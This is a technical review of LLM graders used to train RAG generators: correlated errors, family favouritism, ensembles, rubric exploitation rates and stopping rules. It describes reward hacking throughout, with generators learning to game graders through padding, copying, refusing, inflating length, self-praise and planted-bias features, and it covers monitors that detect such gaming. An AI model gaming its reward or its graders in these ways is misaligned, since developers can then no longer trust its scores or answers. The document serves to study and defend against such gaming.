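The middle row uses a value measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of short texts and asked whether the first text entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. This task is similar to checking whether a passage supports a sentence. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

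Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\bar\phi$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi},$$

which gives 2.18 for the nine judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

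The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. On two other sets of inference questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, a developer would need labelled data to know which judge was best.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which annotators disagreed. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators chose the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

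### Whether a shared family makes errors more alike

Kohli's panel contained two pairs of judges, each pair from one developer. The errors of the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.437 and those of the two Meta models 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 for judges from different developers. The three highest correlations were all between judges from different developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), GPT-4o and Claude (0.588), and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.564). Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven developers left 1.93 effective votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

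On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the gap between same-developer and other pairs was larger, at 0.109. Two pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, and neither consists of two graders fine-tuned from one base model, where a developer has most reason to expect shared errors.

Much larger samples exist for multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, measuring how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. The average was 42% on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on HELM. Random guessing among the wrong options would have produced 13% and 33%, although this is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

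The researchers then estimated how this agreement depended on what the two models had in common. The table gives the increase in percentage points.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | Not measured |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

A common origin does make errors more alike, but on HELM, which includes many commercial models, high accuracy mattered about six times as much as a shared company. Kim and colleagues note that concurrent work by Goel and colleagues, using a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A developer who picks the two most accurate graders from different companies may therefore get more shared errors than one who pairs a strong grader with a weak one.

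Models from different companies can also be closely related. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. For comparison, two Llama models, one of which adds vision to a related language model, agreed on 97% of theirs.

A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of verdicts and writes no text. They took 84 of its most confident errors from seven sets of human-rated texts. Three language model judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, gave the same wrong verdict as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's.

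Human raters had disagreed about most of those 84 texts, so some of the errors may reflect an unclear standard. When the researchers counted all of Jev's errors instead, the judges still repeated them more often than expected by chance on every set. A jury combining the judges never did significantly better than the best single judge.

Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar but weaker pattern with Perplexity's Decider, a model fine-tuned from Qwen3.8-27B. The language model judges repeated 86.5% of Decider's most confident errors, against an expected 47.9%. Decider's training code used an OpenAI model to label some of the examples. Decider may therefore have picked up some of that model's errors, even though its base model came from Alibaba. The researchers can't tell how much this contributed.

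### Whether graders favour their own family

A judge can seem to favour related models because it makes the same errors they do. Kim and colleagues had a model mark other models' multiple-choice answers, using its own answers as the key. If both chose the same wrong option, the judge marked it correct. Judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because they marked right answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

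A faithfulness grader can check claims against the passages, which should reduce this problem. The problem could return if the grader relies on memory rather than the passages, because a generator and a grader with similar pretraining might both treat the 1930 record as common knowledge.

Favouritism is hard to measure because some families write better answers, so a Qwen judge that prefers Qwen's answers may be biased or correct. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the obvious comparison can be. Judges from four open-weight families compared answers to 194 general prompts, and no judge graded its own answers. The table shows the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, with ties counting as half.

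| Family | Wins with its own family's judge (%) | Average wins with the other three judges (%) | Difference (points) | Own judge's preference for it over other families (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | 0 |

The Qwen and Yi judges give their own family's answers the same boost, 7.6 points, relative to other judges of those answers. This comparison removes the effect of answer quality. The last column instead compares how one judge treats different families, which makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look neutral. The other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly, but they rated Yi's much lower than the Yi judge did.

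Judges still favoured answers from their own family when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human preferences on a subset of the answers. Familiarity may explain part of this favouritism. Judges assigned about twice the per-token probability to text from their own family as to text from other families. Adding this probability to the statistical model reduced the estimated favouritism by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused it.

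Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, handle quality more directly, by collecting human scores for every answer. Nine models each answered 596 prompts and then judged all the answers on six qualities, including faithfulness. In simplified form, the researchers modelled judge $j$'s score for an answer with human score $h$ as

$$\text{score} = \delta_j + \beta_j h + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{answer by a relative}],$$

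where each bracket equals 1 if the description is true and 0 otherwise. The first two terms allow a judge to be more lenient than people or less sensitive to quality, so neither counts as favouritism. The family bias is $\lambda_j$.

GPT and Claude judges scored other models in their own families higher than the human scores justified, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but so were the gaps between models. The researchers note that GPT-4o's bias towards itself was about as large as a typical difference of 0.02 between it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates of family bias pool all six qualities, so they don't show how strong the bias is for faithfulness alone. Judges' bias towards their own answers varied by quality. Mistral Large favoured its own answers more on faithfulness than on other qualities, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down on faithfulness.

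Judges may also show less favouritism when they have a clear standard to apply. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had models mark short answers against a correct answer, and reported that the models did not favour their own answers or those of models in the same family. They counted a case as self-preference if a model accepted its own answer and all six other judges rejected it. This happened in less than 1% of cases for three of the four models tested, and in 5.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

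This measure would miss an error that a model shared with its relatives, because they were among the six other judges and a single acceptance removed the case from the count. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B could also arise because it accepts too many wrong answers from all models. But the result is plausible for short answers with a known key, which leave little room for a judge's preferences.

Models do not always favour their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between one of their own answers and another model's answer of similar quality. They scored each judge by how often it chose its own answer, minus how often it consistently picked a given answer when neither was its own. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which answers were of similar quality, so the results depend partly on their judgements.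 Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' and three showed almost no preference. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored +0.226, an earlier V3 scored +0.024 and R1 scored −0.097, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular judge will behave.

### When favouritism matters

Family preference matters most when a developer compares generators from different families. Based on Awuni and colleagues' figures, a Qwen judge could score a Qwen generator several points higher than an equally good Llama one. Averaging the judge's scores with those of two judges from other families would cut a 7.6-point boost to about 2.5 points, but only generators from the same family as one of the judges would get that boost.

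Much of the effect cancels out within a single training run. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so a bonus that every answer receives changes nothing. Such a bonus also cancels out in best-of-n selection and when comparing one generator before and after training.

The bonus may vary between answers, though. If a judge gives higher scores to text it can predict more easily, some of the generator's answers will get a larger bonus than others. Training would reinforce those answers, and the generator could raise its score by writing more like the judge. A judge that tends to phrase things differently might detect this kind of gaming, but none of these experiments trained a generator to test this.

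### Whether gaming carries over

The most controlled evidence on whether gaming transfers between related graders comes from models that are small by current standards. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used T5 language models of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). For each size, they pretrained five models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text the model saw. They then fine-tuned each of the five models five times with different seeds, which gave 25 graders for each size and task.

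The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles in one sentence. The graders for the first two were trained on human preferences. The graders for the news summaries were entailment models, which checked whether the article supported the summary, as in the training runs by Roit and colleagues.

The 25 graders of a given size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Among the largest graders of Reddit summaries, for example, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their differences appeared when one grader chose the best of 64 summaries and the others scored its choice.

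| Who scores the chosen summary | Average score, n = 1 | Average score, n = 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Graders with the same pretraining seed | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Graders with other pretraining seeds | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

Graders from the same pretraining run reproduced 89% of the apparent gain, compared with 76% for graders from other runs. The related graders overrated many of the same summaries. Across the three sizes and two preference tasks, graders from a different pretraining run revealed 1.7 to 3.7 times as much of the disagreement as graders from the same run. Two graders with the same pretraining seed also picked the same summary out of 64 more often, 43% of the time compared with 26% for graders with different seeds.

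These scores don't show how much of the remaining gain was real. All the graders had learned from the same human preferences, so graders from different pretraining runs could still overrate the same features.

### Putting several graders into the reward

If graders make different mistakes, combining them should make the reward harder to game. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five graders that came either from the same pretraining run or from five different ones. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the median or the minimum, or by subtracting the standard deviation from the mean to penalise disagreement. The method made little difference.

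When a single large grader picked the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, its pick beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger T5 model. An ensemble of graders from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five pretraining runs raised it to 90.0%.

Reinforcement learning produced bigger differences. The next table shows the larger T5 model's scores for assistant replies after training against the smallest graders. The ensembles use the mean.

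| Weight of the KL penalty | Single grader | Five graders, one pretraining run | Five graders, five pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, replies did about equally well whether they were trained against a single grader, an ensemble from one pretraining run, or an ensemble from five runs. As the penalty weakened, replies trained against the single grader got much worse, and the ensemble from one run only delayed this decline. The ensemble from five runs did far better, but its score also fell eventually.

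The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the graders, so Eisenstein and colleagues also checked for gaming with PaLM-2, a Google model that had not seen that data. They found more gaming with PaLM-2 than with the T5 model. A check that uses a different base model can therefore still miss some gaming if that model was trained on the same labels as the graders.

Even the most diverse ensembles missed some shortcuts completely. The share of assistant replies written as lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. Every grader in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores didn't reduce the reward.

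Penalising disagreement can't help in such cases because the graders agree. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble captures uncertainty about borderline answers but not about answers far from anything in its training data. On those answers, all the graders can extend the same mistaken pattern.

### Why diversity helped least with faithfulness

On the news summaries, where the reward was faithfulness, ensembles helped only slightly. Using five pretraining runs instead of one made little difference. The summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers, whether the researchers trained against one entailment model or five. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the graders led the generator to the same simple strategy of writing short answers, because these reliably score well on factual support.

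The graders may not have been wrong, since a short, vague summary makes few claims that the article could contradict. If so, the weakness is in the criterion they share, and adding a grader from another family that applies the same criterion doesn't fix it.

The same limit applies to copying in RAG, because any competent faithfulness grader will pass the copied sentences. But a grader from a second family can help when the first grader passes a sentence that the passages don't support or gives full marks to an empty phrase.

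Eisenstein and colleagues published results on overrating by related graders for only the two preference tasks, so they don't show how large the effect is among entailment models. The experiment also understates how different two graders can be, because all its graders were T5 models pretrained on samples of one collection of web text. Graders from two companies differ in more than a random seed, although they may share web pages, benchmark data and text written by the same popular models.

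More recent results don't isolate the effect of family. In experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, generators learned to game small Qwen3 judges and the gaming carried over to GPT-4.1, but the Qwen3 judges had learned from another OpenAI model. The graders that Pham and colleagues used for evaluation differed in size and design as well as origin.

None of these studies reports the experiment needed here, which would involve training generators against a current faithfulness grader, having people label the resulting answers, and comparing how many bad ones get past related and unrelated graders of similar accuracy.

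### How much a second family buys

For ordinary errors, adding any second grader gives most of the benefit. If both graders err on 10% of answers, with the correlations Kohli measured on entailment, a second grader from the same developer would be right on about 51% of the answers the first got wrong, and one from a different developer on about 55%. With the RewardBench correlations, the figures are about 41% and 51%. Using a different family therefore catches 4 to 10 more of every 100 errors the first grader makes, but both graders would still be wrong on about half of those answers.

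The benefit is probably larger when the alternative is a grader fine-tuned from the same base model. Among the largest graders, Eisenstein and colleagues found about twice as much overrating when they checked with a grader from a separate pretraining run, even with the same architecture and training labels. A developer who has trained against a Qwen-based checker should therefore avoid checking the result with another fine-tune of the same Qwen model. Avoiding labels from the same source is also sensible, but it requires knowing where the labels came from.

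A grader from a second model family also helps when the generators being compared come from different companies. It won't remove favouritism, but if the ranking changes with the grader, the developer knows not to rely on a small lead.

None of these figures comes from answers optimised against a modern faithfulness grader, so developers should measure the overlap on their own data. They can collect answers that the first grader passed but human reviewers failed, including some that the grader scored highest, and count how many the second grader also passes. Fifty answers give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out a second grader that repeats nearly every mistake, but too large to detect the 4-point advantage of using a different developer's model in Kohli's entailment data.

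## Measuring during training whether a gain is real

A second grader and a sample of human labels are most useful during a run, when the developer can still stop it before the answers get worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues compared a rising training score with an outside reference throughout several runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their graders checked answers against lists of criteria instead of retrieved passages, but most of the measurements also suit RAG.

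### Rubric rewards in medicine and science

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question. The training grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. The training grader was either OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini or its stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

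A panel of three newer models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same criteria, but its grades were never used as rewards. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were lenient. In science, it wrongly passed 19.8% of criteria and wrongly failed 4.4%.

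In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose until the end. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then stopped improving and was 0.36 at step 450. The early gain was therefore at least partly real, but the training score did not show that progress had stopped.

### The exploitation rate

To find out how much of each increase came from grader errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test questions. They took the criteria that the training grader credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

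$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}.$$

Here is a small example for a question about the Eiffel Tower:

| Criterion | Weight | Credited at step 100 | Credited at step 125 | Panel members who accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the height | 5 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Gives the opening date | 5 | No | Yes | 3 |
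| Explains why the tower was built | 3 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Names the engineer | 2 | No | Yes | 1 |

The last three criteria are new credits, with a total weight of 10. The panel unanimously rejects only the explanation, which has a weight of 3, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. The engineer doesn't count as a wrong credit because only two of the three panel members reject it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. A stronger grader therefore reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained against GPT-4o-mini on the medical questions, reached higher panel scores than the 7-billion-parameter generator, but their exploitation rates rose by a similar amount, about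 25 percentage points.

The rate can rise because the generator gains more wrong credits or because it gains fewer valid ones. If a generator gains 39 wrong credits and 61 valid ones in one interval, the rate is 39%. If it gains 39 wrong credits and only 21 valid ones in a later interval, the rate rises to 65%, even though the number of wrong credits gained hasn't changed. A developer should therefore log both counts beside the rate.

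The panel can also be wrong. Medical and science experts labelled about 6,400 pairs of answers and criteria, and the panel members matched these labels with macro-F1 scores of 79 to 81. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, scored 80, so the labels don't show that the panel was better. Some of the 15–28% may be the panel's mistakes, including errors its members share. The labelled answers came from GPT-4 models, so the panel's accuracy on answers from the trained generators is unknown.

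An outside benchmark gave similar results for the weak grader. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the generator trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain, while the generator trained against GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain.

### Three kinds of grader error

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to describe why the training grader wrongly gave credit in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller OpenAI model to sort the descriptions. The examples below are for the Eiffel Tower.

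- **Partial credit (36.0%).** The criterion requires the height and the opening date, and the grader passes an answer that gives only the height.
- **Reading in what is missing (34.6%).** The criterion requires the answer to say that the tower opened during the World's Fair. The answer says only that it opened in 1889, and the grader infers the rest.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The criterion requires the height, and the grader accepts a sentence about the width of the base because it also concerns the tower's size.

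GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds appeared in nearly the same proportions under both graders, and those proportions barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses in checking rubrics, not weaknesses specific to one model. Both graders came from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show whether another developer's models would make these errors in the same proportions.

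All three kinds could affect a faithfulness grader too. A grader might pass a sentence when the passages support only half of it, imply it without stating it, or merely discuss the same subject.

### The self-internalization gap

Running three large models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs only the generator. They call it the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the generator's prompt and sampled ten answers to each of the 300 test questions. They then calculated the average log-probability per token of those answers twice, with the rubric in the prompt ($\ell_{\text{with}}$) and without it ($\ell_{\text{without}}$):

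$$\Delta = \text{average of } (\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}).$$

If the generator gives each token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is $\ln(0.4/0.5)$, or about −0.22. A gap nearer zero means that the generator already tends to write what it would write if it could see the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training score peaked at or near the end. Across the three generator sizes in medicine, choosing the checkpoint with the best gap lost at most 0.13% in panel score, while choosing by the training score lost between 0.45% and 1.81%.

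The gap could also have closed because the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two runs with GPT-4o-mini and found that the panel's scores for those answers stayed high. Length didn't explain the pattern either, since answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

A RAG developer who uses a general faithfulness score has no list of criteria for each question. The obvious substitute would be a prompt instruction such as "support every claim with the passages", but these experiments didn't test that. Using the gap also means assuming that the rubric describes a good answer.

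### When the rubric itself rewards worse answers

That assumption failed even with the strong training grader. On 500 medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answer to the original's 85.8% of the time when it used the rubric. When the same three models judged the answers without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4% of questions. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

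| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of incorrect claims rose. Mahmoud and colleagues present the imbalance as only a plausible cause because they didn't test it by training on a rebalanced rubric. When judging without the rubric, the judges also had instructions to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors, which may have counted against the trained model.

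A developer tracking HealthBench would not have seen this decline, because the strong-grader model's score there stayed near its peak. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, and about three quarters of the rubric weight rewards content that is present. A reference should therefore differ from the training reward in both what it measures and which model judges. For RAG, a developer needs to compare whole answers as well as use a second faithfulness grader.

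### Planted biases

Natural graders have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a generator is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with CHERRL, a test environment in which they plant a known bias. One judge scores the answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric. A second judge adds 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature: certain words, a friendly closing, self-praise, or a particular format. The generator, Qwen3-4B, is trained only on the total, but the researchers can track both scores.

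They dated the start of gaming to the point when the average bonus had reached about 0.1 and the feature appeared in roughly 15% to 30% of the highest-scoring answers. An average bonus of 0.1 means a fifth of all answers have the feature. Six of the eight runs met both conditions.

The table compares the start of gaming with an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps. The ratio is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. VerInstruct is a set of instruction-following tasks.

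| Run | Odds ratio | Start of gaming (step) |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Generators found a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded already tended to accompany good answers, although six runs can show only a rough pattern. This is probably because training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers before the bonus has much effect. In RAG, copying a relevant sentence tends to accompany good answers more than praising the answer does, so a developer might expect copying to appear earlier.

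Once gaming began, it spread quickly in every run except the one with the format bias. Qwen3-4B could produce that format on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Gaming did not occur in two runs, friendly closings on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, where the feature was rare in the task. A flaw that causes no trouble in a short run may still cause some in a longer one.

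A general benchmark such as Arena-Hard could fail to show the damage. The instruction-following score of the generator that learned to praise itself on VerInstruct fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its Arena-Hard score rose from 10.3 to 10.5.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also gave a language model agent the training logs, without telling it about the planted biases. The agent compared early and late answers, suggested a shortcut, and counted how often it appeared at different checkpoints. In all six runs, it placed the start of gaming within six steps of the researchers' estimated range, for about five cents per run. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 checkpoints missed gaming in three of the six. The comparison included only runs with gaming, so it doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms.

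### An exact checker

CHERRL's main judge is still a language model, whereas *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can calculate every answer's true score. The generator, also a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, explains why a security policy allowed or blocked a request. The program works out which features of the request, such as the user's role, determined the decision, and checks whether the explanation cites exactly those features.

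The researchers then trained the generator for 150 steps against deliberately flawed graders. In the table, selection error is how often the grader prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The true score was 0.731 before reinforcement learning. Where an entry shows two values, they are from two training runs.

| Training grader | Selection error | True score after training |
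|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated policy, with one rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Treats some related features as the same | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.09 | 0.865 |
| Ignores irrelevant features | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
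| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.714 |

Scores that were wrong but mostly in the right order did little harm. The two generators trained with an outdated policy ended with training scores of only 0.619 and 0.458, although their true scores were as good as those from exact training. GRPO uses only the score differences within a group, so the level of the training score is a poor guide to quality, whether it is high or low.

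The graders that did not penalise irrelevant features, or only checked that the cited ones were sufficient, encouraged padding. In one explanation from late in training, the generator cited eight features when only three had determined the decision. Nugget recall has the same weakness in RAG.

Nearly every answer got full marks from the grader that checked only the decision, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The same can happen with a faithfulness reward if every answer in a group scores 1, because training relies on differences between the scores.

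Arunkumar and colleagues estimate the loss in true score, relative to exact training, as

$$\text{loss} \approx \beta \times \text{selection error} \times \text{share of steps with an update}.$$

In the original runs, $\beta$ was 1.81 for graders that scored explanations too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored them too low. This explains why a grader that ignored irrelevant features did about as much damage as one that misread at random, even though half of the first grader's training steps produced no update. Overrating can reward a specific bad habit that the generator can learn, while random errors mostly waste training.

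The size of the effect didn't carry over to new training setups. The sufficiency grader lowered the true score by 0.218 in the original experiments, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten replications. The loss was more than two standard errors above zero in seven of the ten. A developer can compare graders before training by measuring their selection error on pairs of answers whose correct order is known, but can't rely on it to predict the exact loss.

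### What to log for a RAG generator

The faithfulness score needs to be tracked alongside several simple measures because each shortcut shows different signs. Pham and colleagues used the limits for the first four measures to identify shortcuts. The other limits are suggestions based on the failures described so far.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Share of words in runs of five or more that match the passages | Rises by more than 3 points |
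| Length | Average number of words | Falls below 85% of the original |
| Refusals | Share of answers that decline the question | Rises by more than 3 points |
| Empty sentences | Share of the generator's own sentences that the grader passes when given only the question | Rises by more than 3 points |
| Useful content | Supported sentences in the generator's own words, per answer | Falls |
| Repetition | Most frequent sentences across all answers | The same sentence answers unrelated questions |
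| Ties | Share of GRPO groups in which every answer has the same score | Most groups tie |
| KL divergence | Distance from the starting generator | Jumps suddenly |

Pham and colleagues' copy penalty shows why the measures have to be read together. With Qwen3.5-9B, a developer who logged only errors and copying would have seen a large improvement. A held-out judge found that the share of the model's own sentences that were unsupported fell from 4.7% to 0.9%, averaged over five question sets. But the model was refusing most questions, and the number of its own sentences that were supported fell from 2.17 to 1.22 per answer.

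Refusing is correct when the passages don't contain the answer, so the developer should mark in advance which test questions the passages can answer and count refusals on those separately. An average can also hide a gain on one kind of question and a loss on another.

Tied scores within a training group are worth tracking even when the grader is accurate. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 57% of training groups contained either eight right answers or eight wrong ones, which gave the generator almost no signal to learn from. A flat quality curve may therefore mean that the generator has stopped learning, not that it is gaming the grader.

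### How often to check and when to stop

Before training, the developer should record every measure for the original generator on a fixed set of questions as a baseline. Measures that take little compute, such as length and copying, can run on every training batch. Wang measured accuracy and KL divergence every 5 to 10 steps, while Mahmoud and colleagues used their more compute-intensive panel every 25. The right interval depends on how fast the generator changes. Early checks matter because the answers from Pham and colleagues' generator had already become shorter within the first quarter of training.

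One simple stopping rule comes from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*: stop after two consecutive drops in a held-out quality score and keep the best earlier checkpoint. The HealthBench scores from Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs show how it would work with a check every 50 steps:

| Step | Trained against GPT-4o-mini | Trained against GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
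| 150 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 400 | 0.280 | 0.313 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The rule would stop the first run at step 300 and keep the checkpoint from step 200. It would let the second run finish, since that run's score drops only once and then rises. If the rule used the panel's scores, which fluctuated more, it wouldn't stop the first run until step 450.

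In simulated training, the rule caught 99% of the runs with reward hacking and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Checking after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%. The simulated runs with hacking always rose to a clear peak and then fell, so a developer would probably get worse results in practice.

The developer should also pause the run if a shortcut measure passes its limit while the held-out score stays flat, and then read the highest-scoring answers from several checkpoints. Wang, Hao and colleagues recommend identifying a suspicious feature in answers from late in training, counting how often it appears at widely spaced checkpoints, and then reading closely around the point where it starts to rise.

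Choosing the checkpoint with the best held-out score is a mild form of selection on that score. The final comparison with the original generator should therefore use new questions and a reference not used to choose the checkpoint.

### Where human labels fit

People can't score every checkpoint, but a few hundred of their labels can show how far to trust the automatic scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to use answers that both people and the judge have marked. If the judge passes a share $p$ of all sentences, correctly passes a share $q_1$ of the supported ones and correctly fails a share $q_0$ of the unsupported ones, the standard estimate of the true supported share is

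$$\frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose a judge passes 90% of supported sentences and fails 70% of unsupported ones. If it passes 78% of the original generator's sentences, an estimated 80% of them are supported. If it passes 84% after training, the estimate rises to 90%. But training may have taught the generator to write unsupported sentences that this judge misses. If the judge now fails only 40% of unsupported sentences, the corrected estimate is still 80%, so there is no estimated gain.

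The developer therefore needs human labels on the trained generator's answers as well as the original's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of labels to correct the scores of different models without first checking that the judge is equally accurate on each. It also recommends reporting confidence intervals, because a small remaining bias can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal models.

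The choice of answers to label can matter more than their number. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), optimising against an uncorrected judge raised the expected error from 4.0% for the original model to 41.6%. Correcting the judge with labels on the original model's answers reduced the error only to 36.1%. The same number of labels, chosen by a sampling rule designed for optimisation, reduced it to 2.5%. Each question in the experiment had only two possible answers and the researchers calculated the optimised model directly, so the gain may be smaller with long RAG answers.

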